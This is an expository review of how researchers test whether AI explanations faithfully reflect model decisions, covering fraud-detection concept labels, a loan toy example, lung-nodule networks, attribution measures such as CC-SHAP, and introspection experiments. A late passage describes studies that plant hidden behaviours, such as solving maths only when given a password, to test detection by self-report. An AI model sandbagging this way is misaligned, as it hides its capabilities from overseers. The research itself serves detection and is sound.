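All the algorithms except SVM lost little accuracy when 90% of the reasons were missing, and a moderate amount when 99% were. In the FICO data, the remaining 1% was only about 80 reasons. Hind and colleagues left testing on reasons given by people for future work.

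### Reasons chosen by people

Later studies of fraud detection used reasons from professional analysts, and the scores were much lower. Balayan and colleagues scored JOEL, which learned its first concepts from an older system's rules, against both labels from those rules and labels from analysts. They used AUC, the probability that the model scores a random transaction with a concept higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

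| Concept | Rule-based labels | Analysts' labels, before feedback | Analysts' labels, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious Device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Suspicious Customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 12 concepts | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

JOEL reproduced the rule-based reasons well, but its average score against the analysts' reasons was barely better than guessing. For "Suspicious Items" it was much worse than guessing, meaning JOEL tended to give higher scores to the transactions where analysts did not see the problem. Feedback from the analysts corrected this but made the score for "Suspicious Customer" worse. The two sets of transactions were different, which may account for some of the gap. The analysts were also only 60% to 64% accurate in a preliminary check of their fraud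 decisions.

Belém and colleagues found the same gap with about 1,300 human-labelled transactions. Models trained on millions of rule-based labels caught more than half of the fraud while wrongly flagging 5% of honest transactions. They scored only 20% to 30% on a measure that rewards ranking the analysts' concepts above the others. Models trained on 842 human-labelled transactions generally scored higher on concepts, but the best caught only about 15% of the fraud. The rule-based and human labels had little overlap, so a model that learned one set well would often be wrong when judged by the other.

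In *DiConStruct* (2024), another fraud study, analysts labeled the concepts in 2,643 transactions. The researchers used 1,934 of these to train models to label the rest of their data, and evaluated explanations against the analysts' labels. Using analysts' labels reduces the dependence on old rules, but the evaluation still measures how closely an explanation resembles an analyst's.

Some medical researchers use a similar score for heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. *EnsembleSkinNet*, a study of skin-cancer detection, defines "Explainability Accuracy" as the share of images in which the heatmap overlaps by at least 70% with the area that dermatologists marked as the lesion. The average was 93.6%, which the researchers took to mean that the model's visual reasoning matched an expert's. But the dermatologists marked only where the lesion was,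 not which features suggested cancer, so a model could score well while basing its diagnosis on something in that area that a dermatologist would ignore.

### A 95% score from the wrong feature

Perfect data from experts would still leave a more basic problem. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 500 have high debt. Many of those 500 also have many credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. An expert denies every applicant with high debt and approves everyone else. A model uses only the number of inquiries. If there are many, it outputs "deny" and "high debt". If there are few, it outputs "approve" and "acceptable debt".

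| Applicants | Number | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, many inquiries | 475 | Deny, high debt | Deny, high debt |
| High debt, few inquiries | 25 | Deny, high debt | Approve, acceptable debt |
| Low debt, many inquiries | 25 | Approve, acceptable debt | Deny, high debt |
| Low debt, few inquiries | 475 | Approve, acceptable debt | Approve, acceptable debt |

The model matches both the expert's decision and the expert's reason for the same 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so it scores 95% on each. The stated reason also usually fits the facts, since 475 of the 500 people the model denies do have high debt. Yet lowering an applicant's debt, with nothing else changed, would not alter any of the model's decisions.

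Suppose all 500 denied applicants believe the explanation, pay down their debts and apply again with the same number of inquiries. The expert would approve them all. The model would deny them all again and give the same reason, so its decision and explanation accuracy for this group would both be zero. The original 95% depended on the usual link between debt and inquiries, which the applicants broke by acting on the explanation.

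A second model could use debt but have out-of-date debt figures for 50 applicants, and also score 95%. If those 50 are the same people the first model got wrong, the two models give identical outputs for all 1,000 applicants. No score calculated from those outputs could distinguish the models, although paying off debt would help applicants under the second model once their figures were updated.

A lender could partly guard against this by separately checking applicants whose debt and inquiries suggest different decisions. The first model is wrong about all 50 of them. But the lender would have to suspect that inquiries were standing in for debt, and would need enough of these applicants to test. A real credit file has many features, and combinations of them could also stand in for debt.

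The problem is much less serious in tic-tac-toe. The dataset covers every legal position where a move is needed, whereas data on loan applicants covers only the combinations of debt, income and history that occur among borrowers. This leaves few chances for some other pattern to coincide with an opponent's threat. Moving one of the opponent's two threatening pieces to another square usually produces another position in the dataset, and the network gives the right move and reason for about 96% of such positions on average. High explanation accuracy is therefore good evidence that the network's moves respond to the threat, though it does not show what steps the network goes through.

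### Separate routes to the right answer

In the example, the model uses the same wrong feature for its decision and its explanation, but it could also use a different feature for each. If the system's decision is f(x) and its explanation is g(x), decision accuracy compares f(x) with the expert's decision, and explanation accuracy compares g(x) with the expert's reason. Neither score measures whether f depends on what g(x) names, which it must for the explanation to be faithful. Both scores can therefore be high when the explanation is false.

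Suppose one branch of a network bases its decisions on inquiries and the other bases its explanations on debt. Among the same 1,000 applicants, decision accuracy is 95% and explanation accuracy is 100%. The two outputs contradict each other in only 50 cases. In the other 950, both are correct, even though they rely on different information. If a denied applicant paid off her debt, the explanation would change to "acceptable debt" but the decision would still be "deny". Researchers look for this kind of separation by disturbing a model and checking whether both outputs change together.

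TED's merged classes prevent such contradictions, but they do not guarantee faithfulness. The model that uses only inquiries can be written as a classifier with two merged classes but is still unfaithful.

IBM's own experiments show that a model can predict reasons well without making the decision. Hind and colleagues filled in missing reasons with a model that was given decisions the rules had already made. TED lost little accuracy when most of its training reasons came from this model, so the model's reasons must usually have been right. In the skin-lesion tests, a network trained only to predict the group was correct 41.1% of the time, not far below the best joint network's 44.7%.

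*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models that researchers use to explain human choices. A system may predict a choice well and then use a "persuasive narrator" to supply reasons for it. Wang argues that evidence for an explanation should rule out such weaker alternatives. If a narrator given only the outcome could write equally good reasons, their quality would not show what produced the decision. High explanation accuracy does not rule out a narrator of this kind, such as IBM's model for missing reasons.

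Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured whether the explanations from a set of language models agreed with human reasons and whether they were faithful to the same models' decisions. They asked each model which words mattered most, compared its answer with the words people had highlighted, and masked the model's chosen words to see whether its decision changed.

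The two measures could give opposite results. After further training on *e-SNLI*, the model Mistral-7B chose words that matched people's choices better than random words did, scoring 35 out of 100 compared with 27. But masking its chosen words changed 16% of its decisions, while masking random words changed 27%. This may be partly because models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text.

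Human reasons were still a useful guide to what the model relied on. Masking the words people had highlighted changed half of Mistral's decisions. When a model has learned a task well, it often uses the same evidence people do. But how well people's choices compare with a model's own varies. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) found that the words models chose were overall at least as faithful as those people chose.

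### When a human reason is enough

TED's designers aimed to reproduce a user's reasoning, so they do not claim that their explanations describe the model. Codella and colleagues define an explanation as extra information that someone can use to check an output. Ideally, it should let a user work out independently whether the output is correct. A familiar reason makes this easier, and they expect users to trust the system more as its reasons match their intuition. An accurate description of the model could reduce trust if the model reasoned very differently from the user.

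This is a good defence when the user makes the final decision and can check the reason. Suppose a loan officer reviews the outputs of the model that reads only inquiries. She checks whether each denied applicant's debt is really high and whether each approved applicant's debt is really acceptable. She would catch all 50 of the model's errors without learning that it ignores debt. The explanation would also be true of the final decision, because the officer would now approve an applicant who paid off her debt. This works only if the officer checks every case and the stated reason covers everything that matters.

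Doctors can be in a similar position, since a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a study of 116 clinicians using a system trained on experts' annotations. The system's explanations closely matched those of experts. They increased the clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate. The added trust is a poor result if it makes doctors less likely to check.

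A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find an improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. These results are evidence about whether the explanations help doctors, which they can do without being faithful to how the AI decides.

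Some reasons, such as "Promotion Lag" or "Loan information is not trustworthy", are difficult to check. A user who cannot compare the reason with the case has to rely on the system, and explanation accuracy measures only how often an expert would have given the same reason. That may be enough for sorting cases into queues or showing trainees how experts usually justify a decision.

It is not enough for an applicant, who needs to know what would change an automatic decision, or for an auditor. A fixed list of reasons shows what the system can output, not what it can base a decision on. An auditor of the model that reads only inquiries would find "high debt" given as the sole reason for denial, although debt caused none of the denials.

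The designers' defence also assumes that experts' stated reasons reflect their reasoning. Wang cites psychological research suggesting that people may have little direct access to what shaped their judgements, and that they can give convincing reasons for choices that researchers secretly altered. A TED dataset records the reason an expert gives, even if it is mistaken. Suppose a loan officer tends to deny applicants from a certain neighbourhood and sincerely gives "insufficient job stability" as the reason. TED could learn to deny the same people and give the same reason, and its explanation accuracy would be high because it had copied the officer's mistaken reason.

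## Checking whether decision and explanation depend on the same things

An explanation can match an expert's even if a separate part of the system makes the decision using different information. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) raised this objection to two systems for diagnosing lung cancer. Each takes a CT scan of a nodule, a small growth in the lung, and outputs a diagnosis along with ratings of visual attributes, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its margin is. The developers presented these ratings as an explanation of the diagnosis. According to Elton, their only evidence that the two were related was that both came from the same early layers. Those layers extract many features, and the diagnosis may depend on ones that have nothing to do with the attributes.

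### Two lung-nodule systems

The published designs connect the outputs more closely than Elton's description suggests. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the first system, which has five attribute branches. The part that makes the diagnosis receives a hidden layer from each branch, but it also receives the shared image features directly, so it could ignore the branches. The images preserve the nodules' relative size, for example, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge has a stronger known association with cancer than the attributes they used. The network can therefore base a diagnosis on size even though its explanations cannot include it.

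The network's diagnosis agreed with radiologists' suspicions 84.2% of the time. Its rating of roundness was correct only 55.2% of the time, and it would have scored about 54% by always choosing the less round category. It diagnosed one nodule correctly despite getting four of the five attributes wrong, and misdiagnosed another after getting all five right. These cases don't show whether the diagnosis depended on the attributes, because a network can base its diagnosis on a wrong rating.

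The second system, from *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019), represents each of six attributes by 16 numbers, whose overall magnitude gives the attribute's rating. It makes the diagnosis from these 96 numbers alone. But two nodules with identical ratings could still get different diagnoses, because different sets of 16 numbers can have the same magnitude. The numbers for roundness, for example, could also carry information about size. A later system, Proto-Caps, further restricts what the diagnosis can depend on by finding the closest stored example for each attribute and making the diagnosis from those examples (*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, 2024).

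### Elton's two checks

Elton proposed measuring how the outputs are related at the layer where the branches separate. The measure uses mutual information (MI), which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. If one quantity fully determines the answer to a yes-or-no question that is equally likely to go either way, their mutual information is one bit. The relatedness score for an attribute A_j is

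R(A_j) = Σ_i MI(L_i, D) × MI(L_i, A_j)

where D is the network's diagnosis, A_j is its rating of the attribute, and L_i is the activity of unit i in the shared layer. A unit adds to the score only if it is informative about both outputs.

That can happen even if the attribute has no influence on the diagnosis. Suppose a unit is active only when the nodule is large, as it is in half of the scans. When the unit is active, and only then, the diagnosis branch outputs "malignant" and the attribute branch outputs "poorly defined margin", because large nodules in the training data usually had such margins. Each MI is one bit, so the unit adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the score, the most a single unit can add when both outputs are yes-or-no. But if someone sharpened the margin in the scan without changing the nodule's size, neither output would change. Overwriting the attribute branch's output would not change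 the diagnosis either.

The score can also be high when the two outputs depend on different units. The loan network from earlier decides from credit inquiries and explains from debt, and these features point the same way for 950 of 1,000 applicants. Suppose its shared layer has one unit for each feature. Each unit has 1 bit of mutual information with the output it controls and 0.714 bits with the other, only because debt and inquiries usually go together. The score is 0.714 + 0.714, or about 1.43. A network that used debt for both outputs would score 1.51, so a lender could hardly tell the two networks apart by their scores.

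Elton's second check is to train a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the original system, the system must be using something else. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the system uses only the attributes. In the nodule example, the margin rating predicts the diagnosis perfectly. In the loan example, the stated reason predicts the expert's decision for all 1,000 applicants, while the network matches the expert on only 950. The check would be stricter if the second model had to predict the network's decisions, because it would then reveal the 50 applicants for whom the network's decision differs from the one predicted from the stated reason. Elton proposed both checks without testing them in an experiment.

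### Disturbing the input

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the same disturbances affect both the label and the explanation that a joint model produces. They trained T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, to write a label followed by an explanation. They trained one model on *e-SNLI* and two others on versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with written explanations. One version of CoS-E has three possible answers per question, and the other has five.

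T5 represents each word of its input as a list of numbers. In the first test, the researchers added random noise to these numbers, with a variance from 0 to 35. At each level they measured the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the explanations. To measure quality, they trained one model to choose the correct answer from the question alone and another to choose it from the question and the explanation. The difference in accuracy between these two models was the quality score. If noise made the labels much less accurate while the quality of the explanations stayed stable, or the reverse, the labels and explanations could not be closely connected in T5.

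Label accuracy and explanation quality deteriorated together. On the three-answer version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. When asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation at every level up to 15. At 20 it explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 30 it repeated the word "indigestion". The researchers reached the same conclusion on the other two datasets.

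This is a coarse test. At a variance of 20 the model could barely write a sentence, so the label and the explanation would both have failed even if they depended on different words. The researchers also counted a label as wrong whenever the model failed to write the marker between it and the explanation, which makes the two more likely to fail together. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the test sets only a loose threshold for how similar the two breakdowns must be.

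The second test looks at individual words:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to the label and, separately, to the explanation.
2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that contributed most to one output.
3. Retrain the model on the masked text and measure the other output.
4. Compare the result with that of masking the same share of words at random.

Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than masking random words did, though less than masking the words that mattered most for the label. Masking the label's most important words also harmed the explanations more than random masking did. The results were similar for all three datasets.

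Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An explanation that ignored everything the label depended on could hardly report what produced the label, so failing the tests would be strong evidence that the model's explanations are unfaithful. But a model with separate procedures for deciding and explaining could still pass. Explanations in *e-SNLI* had to reuse words that their writers had highlighted as important for the label, so a procedure that only imitated those explanations would need many of the same words as a good classifier. Retraining also shows only whether the masked words contain useful information, not whether the original model used it.

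### Comparing attributions in language models

Parcalabescu and Frank compare the two outputs without retraining the model. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate each input word's contribution to the answer and to every word of the explanation. It divides each contribution by the total size of all the contributions, then averages over the words of the output. The result is one list of numbers for the answer, C_Y, and another for the explanation, C_E. The score is their cosine similarity:

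CC-SHAP = cos(C_Y, C_E)

The score is 1 if the input words contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two patterns of contribution are unrelated. It can be negative if words that make the answer more likely make the explanation less likely.

For example, suppose that debt, inquiries and income contribute 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to a loan decision. If they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation, the score is 0.98. If they contribute 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.40.

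Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are the average scores on *e-SNLI* when the models answered before explaining. The chat versions have had extra training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
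| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The eleventh model, GPT-2, scored 0.05. All the scores are close to zero, though the chat versions usually did better than the base versions. The researchers found no clear relationship with model size. Most of these models were poor at the task. Their accuracy ranged from 21% to 54%, and guessing would give 33%, so the scores may not apply to models that do the task well.

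A low score is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation is faithful only if input words contribute similarly to it and to the answer. That may be too strict for explanations in full sentences. An explanation that truthfully attributes a loan rejection to the applicant's debt might also repeat her name and the size of the loan, and would then depend on words that had no effect on the decision.

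CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which makes large studies slow. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used two faster attribution methods, LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), to compare more than 85,000 answers with about 428,000 explanations. LIG adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from four multiple-choice datasets, then gave five different explanations of each answer.

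The researchers' preferred score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of importance of the input words for the answer and for the explanation. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They found that it separated a model's best and worst explanations more clearly than cosine similarity. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions:

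| Attribution method | Worst of five explanations | Average | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| LIG | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

With LIME, the average was almost the same for correct answers (0.186) and incorrect ones (0.182). A correct answer therefore doesn't indicate that the explanation depends on the same evidence as the answer.

The choice of attribution method made a large difference. Admoni and colleagues used LIME and LIG to rank the same five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but random rankings would give the same figures. If a lender used such a score to choose the most faithful of several explanations, its choice would depend on the method.

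### Training for agreement

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to make their explanations agree more closely with their answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour one over the other. In each pair, the preferred explanation had the highest rank correlation of the five, and the rejected one had the lowest.

For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, this raised the average LIME score from 0.18 to 0.21 and the average for the worst explanations from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy barely changed, going from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training the model only to imitate its best explanations, without showing it the rejected ones, lowered the average score to 0.11. Three annotators rated 80 explanations and found those from the original and trained models about equally plausible, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3, so a user would probably not notice the difference.

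The improvement carried over to new questions. For example, training on a set of easy science questions raised the same model's score on CODAH, a separate set of commonsense questions, from 0.19 to 0.22. But the improvement did not carry over to other attribution methods. Training Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA with LIG left its average score under LIME unchanged at 0.177. For Qwen2.5 7B, a model from another family, the score of the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median score fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

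Admoni and colleagues argue that their training did not exploit the quirks of one attribution method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they had not trained for it. But they calculated both scores from the same attributions, so any error in those attributions would affect both. More importantly, the improvement did not carry over to other attribution methods. A developer could train a model with LIME and report better agreement, and an auditor who used LIG might find no improvement.

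### When the inputs agree and the reason is false

Even with exact attributions, a false explanation could get a CC-SHAP score of 1. The model that uses only credit inquiries, both to deny an application and to output "high debt", would get this score because inquiries account for all of its decision and all of its explanation. The score misses that the stated reason is false because the attributions for the explanation show which inputs led the model to write "high debt", but don't account for what those words mean.

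The comparison would expose the network that bases its decision on inquiries and its explanation on debt, because that network would score 0. It would not expose the model that bases both on inquiries but gives debt as the reason. To catch that model, a lender would have to compare the attributions for the decision with the meaning of the reason and notice that debt contributed nothing to the denial. This is easy when the reason names a field on the application form, but harder for a reason like "Loan information is not trustworthy".

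Parcalabescu and Frank accept this limit and describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tested how well such measures identify faithful explanations. The researchers edited facts that a model relied on, so they knew which explanation fitted the edited model. They then checked how often each measure scored that explanation as more faithful. CC-SHAP did better than two other measures for explanations written after the answer, but no measure beat chance (50%) on every model and task.

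Some researchers therefore study the model's internal computation instead of the input words. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compare which internal values matter for the answer and which matter for the explanation. They identify these values with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Among models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, those trained to follow human preferences tended to give more faithful explanations by this measure.

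Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, object that comparisons of this kind show whether the same parts of a model were active, but not what information those parts held. They instead look inside the model for the content of its explanation. In one example, they ask which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, they take the model's internal values from when it was processing the question, use a tool to translate them into text, and check whether Bergman's name appears.

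They tested four models on questions with this two-step structure. The figures below cover only the questions each model answered correctly, between 7% and 22% of the total.

| Model | Explanation named the correct intermediate step | Step named in the explanation was found inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.8% | 68.8% |
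| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 51.1% |

Explanations were correct more often than they matched what the researchers found inside the model, by 19 percentage points for Mistral. Some of the correct explanations without a match may be facts that the model retrieved only when asked to justify an answer it had reached another way. Others may be faithful explanations that the translation tool missed. A match doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, since a model could represent Bergman's name and still reach its answer by associating *Persona* directly with Sweden.

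## Tests on models whose decision rule is known

When Bhan and colleagues found no trace of Ingmar Bergman inside a model that had named him, they could not tell whether the explanation was false or their tool had missed something. Other researchers avoid this problem by choosing the decision rule themselves. They train a model on decisions that follow the rule, without stating it. Then they ask the model how it decides and compare its answer with the rule.

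The test works only if the rule is hard to guess. Suppose a model learns to favor loan applicants with little debt, and produces the explanation that debt counts against an applicant. The explanation is correct, but a model that ignored debt could produce the same one from general knowledge of lending. If the researchers choose the rule at random, debt is as likely to help an applicant as to hurt her, so an explanation based on common sense would be right only by chance.

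### Scoring a report

Imagine a model that chooses between two loan applicants using three attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. Researchers have given it these random weights:

score = −20 × income + 100 × years in job + 40 × debt

An applicant with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 scores 22. Another with 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 72, so the model chooses the second applicant despite her lower income. Two candidate reports of the weights could be scored as follows.

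| | Income | Years in job | Debt | Correlation with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −20 | 100 | 40 | – |
| Report A | 80 | 60 | −90 | −0.11 |
| Report B | 10 | 60 | 20 | 0.94 |

The correlation is 1 if the reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the true ones, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Report A is nearly worthless as a description of this model, although most loan officers would find it more convincing than Report B. Report B is much better, but it wrongly implies that a higher income helps. A high correlation can hide this kind of error, especially when the true weight is small.

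### Macbeth's condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this test on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo, and Thor was buying a refrigerator. Every choice involved five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without including the weights in the training data.

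Training may not teach a model a rule exactly, so the researchers measured what the models had learned. They had each model make another 5,000 choices, each in a separate conversation, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best accounted for those choices. These learned weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then showed each model 10 more pairs of options per character. Instead of choosing, the model had to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. They averaged the 10 reports and compared the average with the learned weights, because a model that had learned Macbeth's preferences imperfectly should report the weights it actually used.

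| Correlation between reported weights and those the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense cannot explain the later scores. But if the weights and the reports both followed bell curves centred on zero, a report with a correlation of 0.54 would still get the direction of an attribute's effect wrong about 32% of the time. At 0.75, it would be wrong about 23% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

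The researchers trained the models to report their weights using only 50 examples, one for each of 50 characters, and tested them on the other 50 characters. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. They used the assigned weights as the correct answers, not the learned ones. Where the two differed, the model had probably kept some of its original common sense, and the researchers did not want it to improve merely by learning to report that common sense.

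The models were also tested on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on. One example was Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These characters' preferences were not randomly assigned, so a model may choose a cereal using common sense about Jean Valjean and report the same common sense. Its report would then be correct but no better than an outsider's guess. The improvement is more informative than the scores, because the training examples used random weights and could not have taught the models what Jean Valjean likes.

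### Good decisions with bad reports

A model can learn to follow a rule without learning to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with five open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their choices and the assigned weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its weights. The weights reported by the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with the weights those models used, and the researchers could not explain why.

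They then adjusted the training of the largest model and compared an early saved copy with a later one. The early copy's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. In the later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who saw only the decisions would have had little reason to suspect that the early copy's reports were so poor. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, only the 31-billion-parameter version gave accurate reports, and only in some training runs.

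The accuracy of a model's reports seems to depend on where it stores the rule. Reports from Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model were much more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that a rule stored in a late layer comes too late for the parts of the model that put information into words.

Researchers can also plant habits in a model instead of weights. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and tested it on copies left out of that training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried this add-on on seven planted behaviours. It missed some of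 them and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own method detected all seven and made about half as many false reports, but it needs access to the data used to train the behaviour into the model.

### Explaining a model's own computations

Researchers can also learn the true answer by experimenting on a model, without planting anything in it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

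One question was what a feature inside the model responds to. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The correct answers came from a public database of feature descriptions, which other software had written by examining the texts that activate each feature. Another question was how the output would change under activation patching, in which the researchers ran the model on one text, such as "Paris is the capital of", with internal values copied from another, such as "Rome is the capital of". The last question was whether the model would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed a hint such as "Hint: B", and what the new answer would be. To find the correct answer, the researchers removed the hint and ran the model again.

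Researchers trained models on tens of thousands of these answers and tested them on new questions. They also trained other models on the same answers to see whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. These are the percentages of explanations of Qwen3-8B that were completely correct.

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced internal values | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
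| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen's explanations of itself were better than Llama's, but only after training. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the hint mattered in about half.

The results for features suggest that the advantage comes from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. Descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features scored 76.2 out of 100 when the model wrote them itself and 70.3 when Qwen3-8B wrote them. But two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such an advantage follows from how the models are built. A model can use its own internal values directly, while a different model must first learn to translate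 them.

That argument does not apply to the hint questions, where both models read the same text. Qwen could have answered those by working out what it would say without the hint. This gives a correct prediction without any observation of how the hint affected the original answer. Singh and colleagues point out that such self-simulation could also explain the results of an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour.

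Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. Their scores therefore measure how well the copy explains the original's decisions, not the copy's own decisions after training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model on self-reports also changes the behaviour it is reporting, and recommends measuring that behaviour again after training.

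### Recalling a rule or observing it

Plunkett and colleagues' models could not have inferred their weights from choices earlier in the conversation, because they gave each report in a new conversation. It is harder to rule out that they recalled a belief stored during training. Training on Macbeth's choices could have separately made the model choose condos with low ceilings and given it the belief that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The report would then be accurate without depending on whatever produced the choice. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the possibility and do not claim that their models observe themselves deciding.

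A recalled report can still be faithful if the model also uses the stored belief to choose. To investigate whether choices and reports have a common source, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data, but one was built on the copy that reported accurately and the other on the copy that did not. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

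To test whether accurate reports share a source with decisions, researchers switched on only the parts of each model that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their trained behaviour. This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to share a source with the decisions. The test can't establish this for an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. An accurate model with a low score might be producing its reports through a separate process.

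Another test for recall is whether a model's explanations change when its behaviour does. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how hints and other cues had affected its answers before the training. The training changed some of that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A model that had only learned to describe its old behaviour would more often have given the old explanations.

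This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour. Without that training, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In another test, they controlled how often the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% agreed, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below.

### When a correct report is enough

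A loan applicant who wants to know how much her debt counts needs the weight the model reports to be right, whether the model observed, recalled or inferred it. Even an accurate general weight may not explain her own result. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett and colleagues' test concerns stable preferences, not the computation behind any single decision.

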